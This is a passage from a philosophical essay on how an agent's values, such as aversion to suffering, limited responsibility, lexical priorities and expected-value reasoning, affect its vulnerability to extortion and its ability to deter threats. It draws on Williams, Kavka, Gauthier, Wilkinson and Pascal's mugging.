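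Williams's description of Jim's refusal applies directly to such cases. If Jim refuses, the relatives of the dead can truthfully tell him that he could have prevented the killings, but he does not make Pedro shoot. Williams says the captain would be lying if he told Jim "you leave me with no alternative", as are most people who use the phrase.

### How limited responsibility reduces leverage

A target who accepts this can give less weight to harm that others do. Bob's critical risk was 10% before he gave suffering any extra weight. It rises to 20% if he counts harm done by others at half weight, and to 100% if he counts it at a tenth. At a hundredth, he refuses even if he is certain that Alice will act.

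What the threatener demands also matters. The captain asks Jim to kill someone, and a person who feels specially responsible for his own acts will count that killing as especially bad, as well as discounting what Pedro does. In *What Pedro Could Do*, Christopher Woodard considers two versions of this weighting. Jim should still shoot if what people do matters twice as much as what they allow, but not if it matters a hundred times as much, and the threshold is a factor of twenty. Alice asks Bob only for money, and paying her is not a wrong comparable to killing, so limited responsibility protects Bob only by discounting the harm she threatens.

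Williams applies only a limited discount. He thinks the utilitarian is "probably right" about Jim, and he finds it hard to imagine anyone thinking Jim could properly answer that the matter was none of his business. He is more confident about George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support who opposes chemical and biological weapons. An older colleague offers George a job researching them, and if he declines, a more zealous chemist will take it. Williams thinks a utilitarian would be wrong to say that George should accept. Nobody threatens George, but the prospect of someone else doing worse puts the same kind of pressure on him as on Jim.

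Consequentialists reply that the victims suffer just as much whoever is responsible. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* argues that the distinction between doing and allowing harm does not matter, in the right way, to the people who stand to be harmed. A handout on Williams from MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* asks whether it matters to a potential donor to famine relief that government graft, rather than drought, caused the famine. It also suggests that a consequentialist can explain different reactions to Jim and Pedro by their motives, holding Jim less blameworthy. On this approach, Bob can blame Alice entirely and still pay her for the animals' sake.

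Woodard reports a further difficulty, which he credits to the philosopher Shelly Kagan. If doing harm matters more than allowing it, we need a reason to apply this to Jim's actions and not to Pedro's. Pedro would kill twenty people, not merely let them die. Applying the distinction to everyone involved makes his killings look worse, which removes much of the discount that was supposed to protect Jim.

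Woodard also compares Pedro with a runaway trolley that will kill all twenty captives unless Jim shoots one. Jim's responsibility for his own actions is the same in both cases, yet people seem to care whether the threat comes from an agent or an object. A target of extortion who discounts every harm he merely allows will resist Alice, but he will also do less for the victims of floods and disease. To resist threats without neglecting those victims, he needs a reason that applies to Pedro but not to the trolley.

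Woodard proposes that Pedro, unlike a trolley, could respond differently, in the sense that only his will prevents him from letting everyone go. *Reasons, Patterns, and Cooperation*, a review of Woodard's wider theory in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that Jim has an "act-based" reason to shoot, since this saves nineteen lives, and a "pattern-based" reason not to, since refusing is the only way he can play his part in the ideal outcome. For Bob, the corresponding ideal is a world in which Alice makes no threats and nobody pays, but Alice may not play her part. *Pattern based reasons and disaster* argues that, on a plausible account of their weight, such reasons can lead to disastrous consequences, though it suggests that a different account could avoid this.

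A consequentialist can refuse without holding any of these views, because giving in may encourage future threats. Williams gives little weight to a related consideration, the danger of setting a precedent. He argues that if an act really is best in its circumstances, it can lead others to act badly only if they mistake their situation for a similar one. This is reasonable when the worry is that others will imitate Jim. It does not fit extortion, where future captains may correctly conclude from his concession that he will give in again.

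### Moral blackmail

Limited responsibility works best against threats of the form "I will hurt them unless you pay". A threatener can get around it by creating a situation in which the target would himself do wrong by refusing. Keller (2016), in *Moral Blackmail and the Family*, calls this moral blackmail, which he defines as wrongfully manipulating someone's circumstances so that every option except the one the blackmailer wants is morally wrong. He argues that families use it to keep women and girls doing most of the work of caring for vulnerable relatives, and that policymakers use it to shift duties of care from the state to families.

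*Sit-ins, Blockades, and Lock-ons* (Lai 2024) adapts two of Keller's cases. In one, a man who wants a holiday leaves his dog on the doorstep of an acquaintance who has already refused to look after it, knowing that she thinks it wrong to let a dog die. In the other, an official cuts teachers' pay just before the exam period, knowing that they will not strike when their students most need them. To be vulnerable, the acquaintance and the teachers need only recognise a duty to those who depend on them, whether or not they are utilitarians. Lai remarks that being moral seems to make a person vulnerable to exploitation.

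People who reject negative responsibility can also be pressured. Protesters who chain themselves to a railway line rely on the driver's refusal to run anyone over, and someone who draws a sharp line between killing and letting die feels that pressure especially strongly. People who use human shields exploit the same reluctance to kill. Rejecting negative responsibility can therefore weaken threats to harm others while leaving a person exposed to tactics that would require them to kill in order to proceed.

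Lai counts only some such tactics as moral blackmail. In one of his examples, environmental activists lock themselves to tracks that carry coal for export. He assumes for the sake of argument that the mining company already ought to stop shipping coal. The activists then merely add to an existing duty, put only themselves at risk, and act in proportion to the importance of the cause. When activists block an abortion clinic, on the assumption that abortion is permissible, they make a permissible act impermissible, and Lai considers this moral blackmail. He also rejects a variant in which activists tie innocent strangers to the coal line, even though the company's duty is unchanged. Alice's threat is open to both objections, because Bob had no duty to fund her projects and she puts animals at risk instead of herself.

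### When many people hate the same harm

How vulnerable Bob is also depends on how many other people share his concern. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that people with overlapping values may be harder to extort if they can retaliate together against anyone who threatens those values. Their power matters too, so one government that hates a harm may deter more threats than thousands of scattered individuals. If the threatener shares the value, carrying out the threat would hurt her as well.

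In a similar case in the essay, Alice's button destroys $1,000 belonging to each of ten people instead of $10,000 belonging to Bob. If the ten do not cooperate, she can threaten them one at a time. If they always retaliate together, she can gain less from each person but has just as much to lose. Threatening all ten at once is awkward for her because each will hope the others pay, and nobody wants to pay if she may carry out the threat anyway because someone else refused. The essay leaves open whether splitting up in this way would help Bob overall.

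Sharing property divides a loss among its owners, but sharing concern for a victim does not. If ten people split $10,000, each has only $1,000 at stake. If ten people would each give up 10 units to spare the same animal, a threatener could collect up to 100 units from them. Shared concern therefore increases both what she could collect and the number of people who might punish her. Whether it protects them depends on whether they find it easier to organise punishment than payment.

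Rare values get less of this protection. A threat to torture children would outrage almost everyone, including the police. A threat to make insects suffer might trouble only a few people, and the rest might see no reason to intervene. MacAskill's edition gives an example in which the same indifference is helpful: if most people care little about the welfare of digital beings, and improving it takes few resources, the minority who do care can get large improvements through trade. But the majority will not object much to threats against those beings either. Suffering-focused people are therefore more exposed when their concern extends to beings that others ignore than when it is for severe human suffering, which horrifies almost everyone.

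Hostility to extortion in general could also protect unpopular values. *Factors of extortion scenarios* distinguishes this from disapproval of a particular threat. People who think nobody should profit from threats may punish Alice even if they don't care about the animals. According to the essay, however, their disapproval may not extend to retaliatory threats. If Alice can persuade others that Bob wronged her first, they may condemn her only if they also object to the cruelty itself.

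## Absolute priorities and threats that are unlikely to be carried out

A target who gives extreme suffering lexical priority over everything the threatener demands has a critical risk of zero, so he gives in however unlikely the threat is to be carried out. Suppose he owns 100 units of resources that he can spend only on art and education, and Alice threatens to cause 10,000 units of extreme suffering unless he hands everything over. If he thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that she will act, refusing adds 10 units of extreme suffering in expectation. At one in a billion, it adds only 0.00001 units. He considers even this worse than losing all the art and education, so he hands everything over in both cases.

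Calling extreme suffering infinitely bad, the obvious way to represent its priority, makes every positive probability of it equally bad, because infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity. Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* gives the example of a doctor who treats a patient's death as infinitely bad and so could not prefer a medicine with a 1% chance of killing the patient to one with a 20% chance. Similarly, Alice might do the harm even if her target pays, so he would count both paying and refusing as infinitely bad and have no reason to pay.

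Smith instead scores outcomes on separate scales. In his example, where lives take priority over headaches, the doctor compares the expected number of deaths first and considers headaches only to break a tie. Under this method, Alice's target pays whenever paying reduces expected extreme suffering, however slightly.

### What else the resources could do

Now suppose that each of the target's 100 units could prevent one unit of extreme suffering elsewhere. Alice again threatens to cause 10,000 units of extreme suffering, with a 1-in-1,000 chance of carrying out the threat. Refusing still adds 10 units of suffering in expectation, but each unit he pays now leaves one unit of suffering unprevented, so he pays at most 10. If Alice demands all 100, his critical risk is 100/10,000, or 1%. He refuses because the actual risk is only 0.1%.

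The lexical ranking doesn't change this result, because both sides of the comparison are on the higher scale. He gives up everything only if his resources have no other use against extreme suffering, or if Alice can raise the threatened harm faster than its probability falls. If she threatens 100,000 units and he still thinks there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that she will act, the expected harm is 100 units and she can take everything he has. If the larger threat makes him think she is ten times less likely to act, he still gives up at most 10.

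Money usually has another use, since a person can donate it to relieve severe pain. A consistent believer in lexical priority would probably have committed most of his money to this already. A threatener does better to ask for something the believer can't use to relieve such pain, such as his silence, his vote, or his help in inflicting less severe harm on others.

The blog essay *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism* describes a demand of this last kind. A mugger threatens to cause one case of extreme suffering unless the target makes a million people suffer almost as badly. The target agrees, and keeps agreeing as the mugger adds more people. In the essay, he has to be sure that agreeing will prevent the extreme case, but on Smith's two-scale method any reduction in its probability is enough.

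A commenter who defends the lexical view replies that the essay assumes what it needs to prove, that suffering just below the extreme kind is almost the same as extreme suffering. He thinks the two feel very different, and that one could keep making extreme suffering slightly milder without ever reaching the lower category, just as subtracting a third from 1, then a ninth, then a twenty-seventh, never gets down to 0.2. If he is right, the mugger's demand looks less absurd, since the million are spared a very different kind of suffering. But the mugger can still increase the number without limit, so the target is just as exploitable even if the reply justifies his ranking.

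The essay also considers a version in which enough milder suffering can add up to an amount that no joy can offset. This stops the mugger from adding victims without penalty, but it lets her use a milder threat. If total suffering is just below the threshold, she needs to threaten only the pain of stepping on a Lego brick, and the target will give up any amount of joy to prevent it. If the total has already passed the threshold, preventing any further pain also takes priority over any amount of joy.

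### The expected amount and the chance of any

So far the target has minimised the expected amount of extreme suffering. A different target might instead minimise the chance that any occurs. The table shows the most that each target would pay in response to the 1-in-1,000 threat of 10,000 units, assuming that both keep their resources when paying makes no difference to extreme suffering.

| Situation | Minimises the expected amount | Minimises the chance of any |
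|---|---|---|
| His 100 units would end all existing extreme suffering | 10 | 0 |
| There is far more extreme suffering than he could end | 10 | 0 |
| There is no other extreme suffering for his resources to prevent | 100 | 100 |

In the top row, giving up even one unit guarantees that some extreme suffering will remain, while refusing leaves only a 1-in-1,000 chance of any. In the middle row, which resembles the actual world, extreme suffering will occur whatever he does, so neither Alice's threat nor his own donations change the chance that some occurs. This means he can't be extorted, but also that he has no interest in helping anyone.

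In the bottom row both targets pay everything, but they respond differently to the size of a threat. Someone who minimises the chance of any extreme suffering would do as much to stop a threat to one person as a threat to 10,000. If he could buy off only one of two threateners, he would choose one who had a 2-in-1,000 chance of torturing a single person over one who had a 1-in-1,000 chance of torturing a million. Threatening one person is enough to make him pay everything, and a threatener gains nothing by adding victims.

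### Absolute rules under uncertainty

Theories that forbid certain acts whatever the consequences face a similar problem. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Smith and Jackson (2006) imagine a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him, and nobody knows whether he is doing it on purpose. If the rule forbids killing the innocent but allows killing an attacker, the theory has to specify how sure we must be that he is an attacker before we may shoot.

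Huemer's *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) extends the problem to every view that ranks one consideration absolutely above another. If the priority applies at any probability above zero, it overrides every other consideration, because almost any act has some chance of doing the forbidden thing, such as breaking a promise one has forgotten making. A target with this view gives in to every threatener. If the priority applies only when the harm is certain, it almost never applies, because almost nothing is certain. The target can then weigh extreme suffering against other considerations whenever a threat is less than certain.

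A natural compromise is to apply the priority only to threats with more than some probability of being carried out, say 1%. Less credible threats are then weighed against lesser goods in the ordinary way. Huemer objects that under such thresholds, acts that are acceptable individually can be unacceptable in combination. Suppose a hundred people make threats, and each has an independent 0.9% chance of carrying hers out if the target refuses. The target is permitted to refuse each threat, but if he refuses them all, there is about a 60% chance that at least one will be carried out.

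The target could avoid this by applying the threshold to the whole series of refusals. Huemer replies with an example from criminal trials. If it is absolutely wrong to impose more than a certain risk of punishing an innocent person, and we add up the risks from millions of trials, then almost any justice system is forbidden. If each juror instead counts only the risks from his own trials, the standard of proof depends on which juries he has served on before. Similarly, whether the target must pay Alice would oddly depend on how many other people he had already refused, so she would benefit from making her threat later.

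Another defence limits the risk to each person rather than the risk that someone will suffer. Huemer shows that this can favour far worse acts. Suppose the limit is 10%. A threat with a 10.1% chance of leading to one named person's torture exceeds it. But if Alice promises to torture one of ten groups of a million people, chosen at random, each person's risk is only 10%. The target must therefore give in to the first threat but may refuse the second, even though refusing means that a million people are sure to be tortured.

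Smith's remedy is to ignore very improbable outcomes. This allows someone to drive to a pharmacy for a friend's headache pills despite the tiny chance of killing somebody on the way. He accepts that the probability cut-off may depend on the circumstances, including the stakes. Although this flexibility is sensible in the driving case, it is risky for a target of extortion, because a threatener can raise the stakes by adding victims and so lower the cut-off meant to protect the target.

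Smith also sees a problem with his own remedy. If we ignore risks smaller than 1 in 5 million, we may give a friend with a headache a pill from a pile of ten million identical pills, even though one of them is poisoned. Smith worries that such cases could undermine the whole framework, and proposes to define negligible risks by how abnormal an outcome would be rather than how improbable it is. This might let a target ignore someone who claims to have magic powers. It offers less protection against Alice, since a person doing what she said she would do isn't very abnormal.

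Huemer prefers to give every consideration a finite weight and multiply it by its probability, as the yield rule does. The critical risk is then always above zero. Such a view can still hold that no number of headaches is as bad as a death. In Smith's example, the first headache counts as a loss of 1, the next adds a half, the next a quarter, and so on. The total never reaches 2, so a death that counts as a loss of 2 is always worse. But a 1-in-1,000 chance of a death counts as only 0.002, far less than one headache.

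Smith notes the drawback that one person's headache counts for less than another's just because it comes later in the list. The protection also holds only while the number of deaths is limited, since each further death adds another 2.

### Pascal's mugging

Even without a lexical ranking, a very unlikely threat can dominate a decision, as in the problem known as Pascal's mugging. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, posed it in 2007. A stranger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use powers from outside our world to simulate and kill a number of people too large to write out in ordinary notation. His story is almost certainly false. But if the target gives it any fixed nonzero probability, however small, the expected harm outweighs the loss of five dollars once the number of threatened victims is large enough.

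The same story works on the linear target from earlier, whose values have no lower bound. If he puts the chance at one in a trillion, the stranger can take all 100 of the target's units by mentioning ten trillion victims.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2009 version replaces the threat with a promise. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and offers to come back with an enormous reward. This is not extortion, since refusing leaves Pascal no worse off than if they had never met, but it works on some people on whom threats do not. A self-regarding man might want as many shrines to himself as possible. If he thinks a threat to his property has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being carried out, he should give up at most a trillionth of what he owns to avert it. But if a stranger offers him more than 100 trillion units of resources for his 100, and he thinks the offer has the same chance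 of being honoured, he should accept, given his values.

Resource-linear values are therefore enough for the promise to work, whereas the threat requires a target whose values have no floor.

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* shows how widespread the underlying problem is. Fanaticism here means that for any modest guaranteed value and any tiny probability, there is some finite prize large enough that a gamble with that probability of winning it is better than the guaranteed value. This follows from maximising expected value if total value grows without limit in proportion to the number of good lives. Wilkinson thinks that almost any plausible theory of value gives fanatical verdicts when combined with expected value. The problem can also arise without a threat, as in his case of a donor who must choose between saving a life from malaria and funding research with a minute chance of creating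 infinitely many blissful lives.

Rejecting fanaticism is harder than it looks. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the reward by ten and reduces its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has a less than 1 in 10²¹ chance of living another day.

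To avoid this, one must either refuse an exchange at some point, however much larger the next reward is, or deny that "better than" is transitive (that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C). Beckstead and Thomas call refusing "timid" and accepting the whole series "reckless". They note that the same problem arises with years of suffering. A person who is reckless about suffering would accept many years of it for certain to avoid a tiny chance of a vastly longer period, which makes him the ideal target for Yudkowsky's mugger. A timid person can resist the mugger, but he must sometimes refuse to swap a vast amount of suffering for a far smaller amount that is only slightly more probable.

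### Putting a floor under harm

If the target's values treat no outcome as worse than 10,000 units of suffering, then averting a threat that has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being carried out is worth at most a hundred-millionth of a unit to him. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that the badness of harm has such a limit, because further years of a bad life do not seem to become less bad as they accumulate.

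A floor also makes a target's choices depend on scale. Suppose he can accept one unit of suffering for certain or run a 10% risk of 20 units. The risk carries an expected 2 units, so he accepts the certain unit. If both amounts are 2,000 times larger, he can accept 2,000 units for certain or run a 10% risk of 40,000. Because of the floor, he counts the 40,000 as 10,000, so he puts the expected suffering at only 1,000 units and takes the risk. Wilkinson finds such reversals implausible when the quantities are amounts of moral value rather than money or apples, since each added unit of moral value is by definition worth the same as the last.

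Remote events also affect how much the target cares about a threat. If 9,999 units of suffering have already occurred in a distant galaxy, he is one unit above his floor, so Alice's threat to add 10,000 more counts as only one unit to him. He would care just as little about a famine that caused as much suffering. Beckstead and Thomas make this objection to timid views in general, and Wilkinson develops it into a version of the "Egyptology objection", which is that a person deciding what to do today might first have to find out how well life went in ancient Egypt.

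The target could instead apply the floor separately to each threat, so that earlier suffering makes no difference. But then Alice can double the weight of a threat of 20,000 units by dividing it into two threats of 10,000. To stop her, the target needs a rule for deciding when two threats count as one.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

The target might treat probabilities below some level, such as one in a million, as zero. He could then ignore the mugger's story without assuming a limit on how bad things can get. But he would still be vulnerable to a 1-in-1,000 threat from Alice, unless he set the level so high that he also ignored many ordinary dangers.

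Beckstead and Thomas point out that the simplest form of this rule depends on how we describe outcomes. If Alice could mistreat the animals in a million slightly different ways, each might be improbable enough to ignore, even though she is quite likely to do one of them. They suggest a better rule that ignores the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. A target who used it would add up the probabilities of everything at least as bad as the threatened harm before deciding whether to ignore that harm.

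Even the improved rule has an abrupt threshold. If a threat to torture everyone on Earth has a 0.9 in a million chance of being carried out, it can only break a tie, but at 1.1 in a million, averting it may be worth everything the target owns. Wilkinson argues that those who reject fanaticism must either accept such abrupt changes or let their choices depend on scale, as in the previous example. People can't estimate probabilities precisely enough to know which side of such a threshold they are on. A threatener who could make herself seem very slightly more credible would have a strong reason to do so.

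Many people will still find it absurd to pay the mugger. Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment he cites, many people considered a medical operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. This gives us less reason to trust the intuition, but it doesn't show that fanaticism is true, and many people find fanaticism absurd even after doing the arithmetic correctly.

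### Larger claims and opposite threats

The mugging works only if the probability the target assigns to the threat stays the same, or falls slowly, as the claimed number of victims rises. The target may have good reason to lower it quickly, since most people who claim to control the fate of trillions are lying or mistaken.

Whether exaggerating a threat increases its expected harm depends on how fast its probability falls. Suppose Alice makes her 10,000-unit threat ten times larger. If the probability halves, the expected harm rises from 10 units to 50. If it falls to a tenth, the expected harm stays at 10, and if it falls to a hundredth, the expected harm drops to 1. Threateners therefore have no reason to exaggerate to a target who lowers the probability at least in proportion to the size of the claim.

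There is an argument that the probability of a threat should fall in proportion to the number of people threatened. Only a few people can be in a position to decide the fate of a trillion others, so anyone should start out thinking it extremely unlikely that his own five-dollar payment will do so. But this is a problem if the threat is real, because someone who starts with a probability of one in 10¹⁵ and then sees evidence that makes the claim a million times likelier will still put the chance at about one in a billion. He also can't adopt a lower probability just because it would protect him. His probabilities should follow his evidence, which can make a large threat credible, as when a general known to have missiles threatens millions of people.

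This reply also doesn't change whether a target is fanatical. Under Wilkinson's definition, a target is fanatical if, at any fixed probability, however low, a large enough prize would make the gamble worth taking. If larger claims are always much less probable, a fanatical target may never face a mugging that works, but he would still pay if he did.

Another reply is that opposite threats cancel out. For every possible stranger who would torture trillions if the target refused to pay, there might be one who would do it if the target paid. But this works only if the probabilities match exactly. Suppose the target thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that the stranger will do the harm if refused, and a 0.9-in-a-trillion chance if paid. The difference is a tenth of the original probability, so the stranger can get the same effect by threatening ten times as many victims. An exact match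 would be surprising, because what people say they will do is usually at least weak evidence of what they intend.

The cancellation argument is even weaker in Alice's case, because she has an ordinary motive to carry out her threat if the target refuses and none if he pays.

### The cost of being known to pay

The risk that paying will invite further threats matters especially to a target with lexical priorities. Those threats may lead to extreme suffering, so the target can weigh them against the present threat, even if it cannot weigh the money against it.

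Let D be the harm that Alice threatens and q the chance that she will carry it out if her target refuses to pay. Suppose that if he pays, others learn of it, and the chance that someone later causes an equal harm rises by r. Refusing then adds qD of expected extreme suffering, and paying adds rD. If his resources have no other use against extreme suffering, he should refuse whenever q is less than r. This raises his critical risk from zero to r.

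Since D appears on both sides, making the threat larger doesn't help Alice. If r is 1 in 500, the target refuses her 1-in-1,000 threat whether she threatens 10,000 units or 10 trillion. This holds only if future threats grow with hers, which is likely when threats are only words, because anyone who hears that a claim about trillions of victims worked can make the same claim.

The protection disappears if nobody will learn about the payment and Alice will not return, because r is then close to zero. It is also weak against a highly credible threat, because if q is 50%, paying would have to be very dangerous to justify refusal. This calculation leaves out a further advantage of refusal, which is that a target already committed to not paying may prevent some threats altogether.

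The effect on future threats also weakens one of Wilkinson's replies to critics of fanaticism. A critic may say that nobody lives long enough for such improbable gambles to succeed. Wilkinson replies that countless people make moral decisions, so if they all maximise expected value, even very improbable gambles will eventually succeed. This is reasonable when the gambles come from nature, since taking precautions against diseases and asteroids does not make them more common, but muggers may well become more common if everyone pays them.

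## Whether agents averse to causing suffering can threaten back

Bob cannot guard every animal that Alice might mistreat, but he might deter her with a counter-threat to harm her if she makes or carries out her own threat. A simple argument suggests that people like Bob are bad at this. A counter-threat deters Alice only if she believes that Bob will carry it out. If he threatens to hurt her or her family, carrying it out would cause suffering, which is what he most wants to prevent, and would not undo what the animals had already suffered. Alice knows this because she chose her threat by working out what Bob cares about, so she ignores him.

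Each step is a matter of degree. Punishing someone usually hurts the punisher, as Ellsberg pointed out, so a selfish target would also hesitate before retaliating. Bob's values give him a further, moral reason to hesitate. Alice has no such reason because animal suffering doesn't bother her, and this puts Bob at a disadvantage even if each could hurt the other equally badly.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest in the Forethought essay that people who hold the correct moral view, whatever it is, may be less likely to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat. They give no model of this, and they are discussing who makes threats, not who responds to them. The 120/80 example from Nash's model shows how such a loss could happen. The target pays 20 of his 100 units to prevent harm to animals that he considers as bad as losing 50 units.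 If the threatener keeps returning with the same demand, and he treats each demand as the last, five payments leave him with nothing, even though she never carries out the threat.

### What a counter-threat costs

Suppose the target in this example can answer an executed threat with a penalty. It costs the threatener h units and costs him c units. It also causes suffering that he considers as bad as losing a further m units. Without the penalty, a breakdown in the talks leaves her with 90 units and him with the equivalent of 50. With it, they have 90 − h and 50 − c − m. Nash's formula then gives:

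target's share = 80 + ½(h − c − m)

The counter-threat therefore helps him only if h is greater than c + m. The table shows the results for a penalty with h = 30 and c = 5.

| Counter-threat | Threatener's position if talks fail | Target's position if talks fail | Threatener's share | Target's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 50 | 120 | 80 |
| m = 0 | 60 | 45 | 107.5 | 92.5 |
| m = 25 | 60 | 20 | 120 | 80 |
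| m = 40 | 60 | 5 | 127.5 | 72.5 |

In the last row, the threatener gains from the target's ability to punish her, because a breakdown now hurts him more than it hurts her. This happens only if he has committed himself to using the penalty. If he were free to choose, he would leave it out and keep 80 units, so the effect of his aversion to causing suffering is that he loses the 12.5 units he could otherwise have won back. Even without that aversion, this penalty would not restore him to 100. To do that, it would have to make the threatener lose 40 units more than he does, because the original threat would make him lose 40 more than she does.

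Nash's model leaves out the chance that a counter-threat will make the threatener back down. *Factors of extortion scenarios* comes closer to covering this by giving Bob a button to answer Alice's, which costs her $500 to press. Bob's button destroys $2,000 of her money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it in reply, the situation is the same as if he had no button and hers cost her $2,500 and him $11,000 (the essay assumes that he can go into debt). The ratio of her possible gain, $1,000, to her possible loss falls from 2 to 0.4. If she is committed to pressing her button whenever he refuses, she now needs at least a 71% chance that he will yield, up from 33%, to avoid losing money on average.

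Most of this protection disappears if she doubts that Bob would press his button. If she thinks there is only a 10% chance that he would, a 41% chance that he will yield is enough for her.

If Bob is certain to retaliate, refusing also becomes riskier for him. His loss if Alice acts rises from $10,000 to $11,000, which lowers his critical risk from 10% to about 9%. If his retaliation also caused suffering that he considered as bad as losing $30,000, his critical risk would fall to about 2.4%. He would then be easier to extort, unless the prospect of retaliation made Alice at least four times less likely to act.

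### Penalties that cause little suffering

Everything so far depends on m, which can be very small. In the two-button example it is zero, because the buttons destroy only money. Bob could also destroy an empty monument that Alice is proud of, stop trading with her, persuade others to exclude her, or report her to the police. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that legal prosecution and similar retaliation may be one of the main reasons extortion is fairly rare. It also recommends being generally cooperative, since someone who threatens a good trading partner loses future trade.

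Some of these penalties cause more suffering than they seem to. Prison causes more than a fine, and ending trade with a dictatorship may impoverish the people it oppresses. In *Devil's bargains and the real world*, Lewis (1984) makes a similar objection to nuclear retaliation against the Soviet Union. He argues that most of it would fall on people who are victims of their government and obey it out of fear. How morally bad a penalty is therefore depends partly on how well Bob can confine it to the people responsible.

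It also depends on his moral view. If a penalty destroys goods without causing suffering, someone who cares only about suffering can threaten it more easily. Suppose the penalty destroys 30 units that Alice would have spent on making people happier, and that losing this happiness causes no suffering. A classical utilitarian who values her spending half as highly as his own has m = 15 and gets 85 units in the example above. A strong negative utilitarian has m = 0 and gets 92.5.

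Lexical priority for extreme suffering can have a similar effect. It makes a target give in to very improbable threats, but it can also make him a credible enforcer of milder punishments, such as fines and boycotts. He has an overriding reason to carry out such a punishment if doing so even slightly reduces the chance that someone will later cause extreme suffering, provided that it doesn't use resources that could prevent more such suffering elsewhere. If Alice understands his values, she should believe that he will punish her.

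Bob can make some threat in return unless the only way to hurt Alice is to cause serious suffering. For that to be true, she would have to own nothing he could reach, want no trade with anyone he could influence, and have no fear of the law. This would be unusual for an extortionist, since she wants a concession from Bob and he may be able to spoil her plans for it. An anonymous or very distant threatener may be out of reach, but in that case a ruthless target could not punish her either.

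### Intending to do something wrong

Sometimes no mild penalty will deter an attacker. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) describes a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. Its leaders know that retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and achieve nothing that could justify their deaths. They can't rely on bluffing, because the enemy would probably find out through leaks or spies. Intending to retaliate would very likely prevent the attack, and retaliating would do at most about as much harm as the attack itself.

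Kavka derives three paradoxes from situations like this:

- It can be right to form an intention to do something that it would be wrong to do, because the intention itself prevents a disaster.
- A rational and morally good person cannot form this intention, because he knows that he would have conclusive reasons not to act on it.
- It can therefore be right for a good person to try to corrupt himself, for instance through a programme of re-education that leaves him caring more about retribution than about innocent lives.

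A footnote credits Donald Regan with a more direct route to the third paradox. In his example of extortion, a villain threatens to kill a great many hostages unless a good man corrupts himself, so the concession demanded is the man's own virtue.

The second paradox closely resembles the argument against Bob, but it applies to far more people, since anyone with ordinary scruples about killing civilians faces it. Kroon's *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* adds that the problem does not depend on the victims being innocent, because even consequentialists agree that retaliation is wrong when no good outweighs the harm. When only a massacre would deter, suffering-focused people are in the same position as most other decent people. But they may also face the problem with milder penalties, which others consider acceptable and they find too cruel.

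Kavka expects few real situations to meet all his conditions, since bluffing is usually promising. Bluffing works less well for poor liars, for groups that make decisions collectively, and against an opponent who knows the defender well. A movement that publishes its moral views and debates its strategy openly would have particular trouble bluffing.

The philosopher David Gauthier once held that if it is rational to form an intention to retaliate, it is also rational to carry it out. Lewis replied that forming the intention and carrying it out are separate acts at different times, and that the first can be right even if the second is wrong. Ten years later, in *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) withdrew his defence of deterrence. He imagines two farmers who maintain a lane together. One plans to stop helping because he knows that the other needs the lane and will repair it alone. She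 could threaten to let it fall into ruin. But if he still stopped helping, carrying out the threat would leave her worse off than if she had never made it, so Gauthier concludes that carrying it out would be irrational. A rational person who foresees this can't sincerely make the threat.

A general policy can succeed where a single threat fails. In another of Gauthier's examples, a firm retaliates against every competitor that cuts its prices. One act of retaliation may lose money, but it is still rational if the firm is better off with the policy than without it. This does not extend to what he calls apocalyptic threats, which would be so disastrous for the person who carried them out that no benefit from the rest of the policy could make up for it.

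This test can include moral losses, because Gauthier allows a person's aim to be that the world should go well from his own point of view. Suppose the target in the 120/80 example would otherwise give up 20 units each time someone threatened him. He adopts a policy of refusing every demand and punishing every executed threat. When the policy deters a threat, he loses nothing. When it fails, he loses 50 units from the harm, 5 from punishing, and m from the suffering that the punishment causes. The policy is better than giving in if it deters more than about 64% of threats when m is zero, about 79% when m is 40, and about 98% when m is 1,000. His aversion to causing suffering therefore rules out the harshest policies more readily than mild ones.

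MacIntosh (2013) proposes that a person who would benefit from making a threat should first change his aim to one that carrying out the threat would serve. Bob would have to care less about suffering, or at least about Alice's, which is close to the self-corruption Kavka describes. Bob may also find this hard to do deliberately. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, asks how people could persuade themselves that pointless retaliation is rational when their only reason for believing it is that the belief would be useful.

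Bob may not need to change himself, because people who care about victims often want to hurt those who harm them. Lewis thinks vengefulness is inseparable from love of one's country. If Bob's concern for animals is similar, Alice may be wrong to assume that he would calmly compare amounts of suffering after she mistreated them. *Factors of extortion scenarios* also suggests that people find it psychologically easier to commit to retaliation than to extortion.

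He might also decide that Alice's suffering should count for less because she brought it on herself. Farrell, in *Justification of Deterrent Violence*, argues that we can justify some deterrent violence on the same grounds as self-defence. Farrell starts from the premise that a wrongdoer may knowingly force someone to choose between harming the wrongdoer and suffering harm. This view lowers m for penalties that fall only on the threatener. A strict negative utilitarian can't accept it, because he gives the threatener's pain the same weight as anyone else's.

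### Leaving retaliation to others

Kavka mentions that a target can also hand the decision to retaliate to people known to be eager to punish the offence, or to machines that retaliate automatically. A reliable machine can deter Alice even if she doubts that Bob would choose to punish her. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour think that Gauthier's original calculation makes sense only if such precommitments guarantee that the threats will be carried out. Lewis says a defender might also deter others by making them fear his uncontrolled rage, or by leaving them unsure what he will do.

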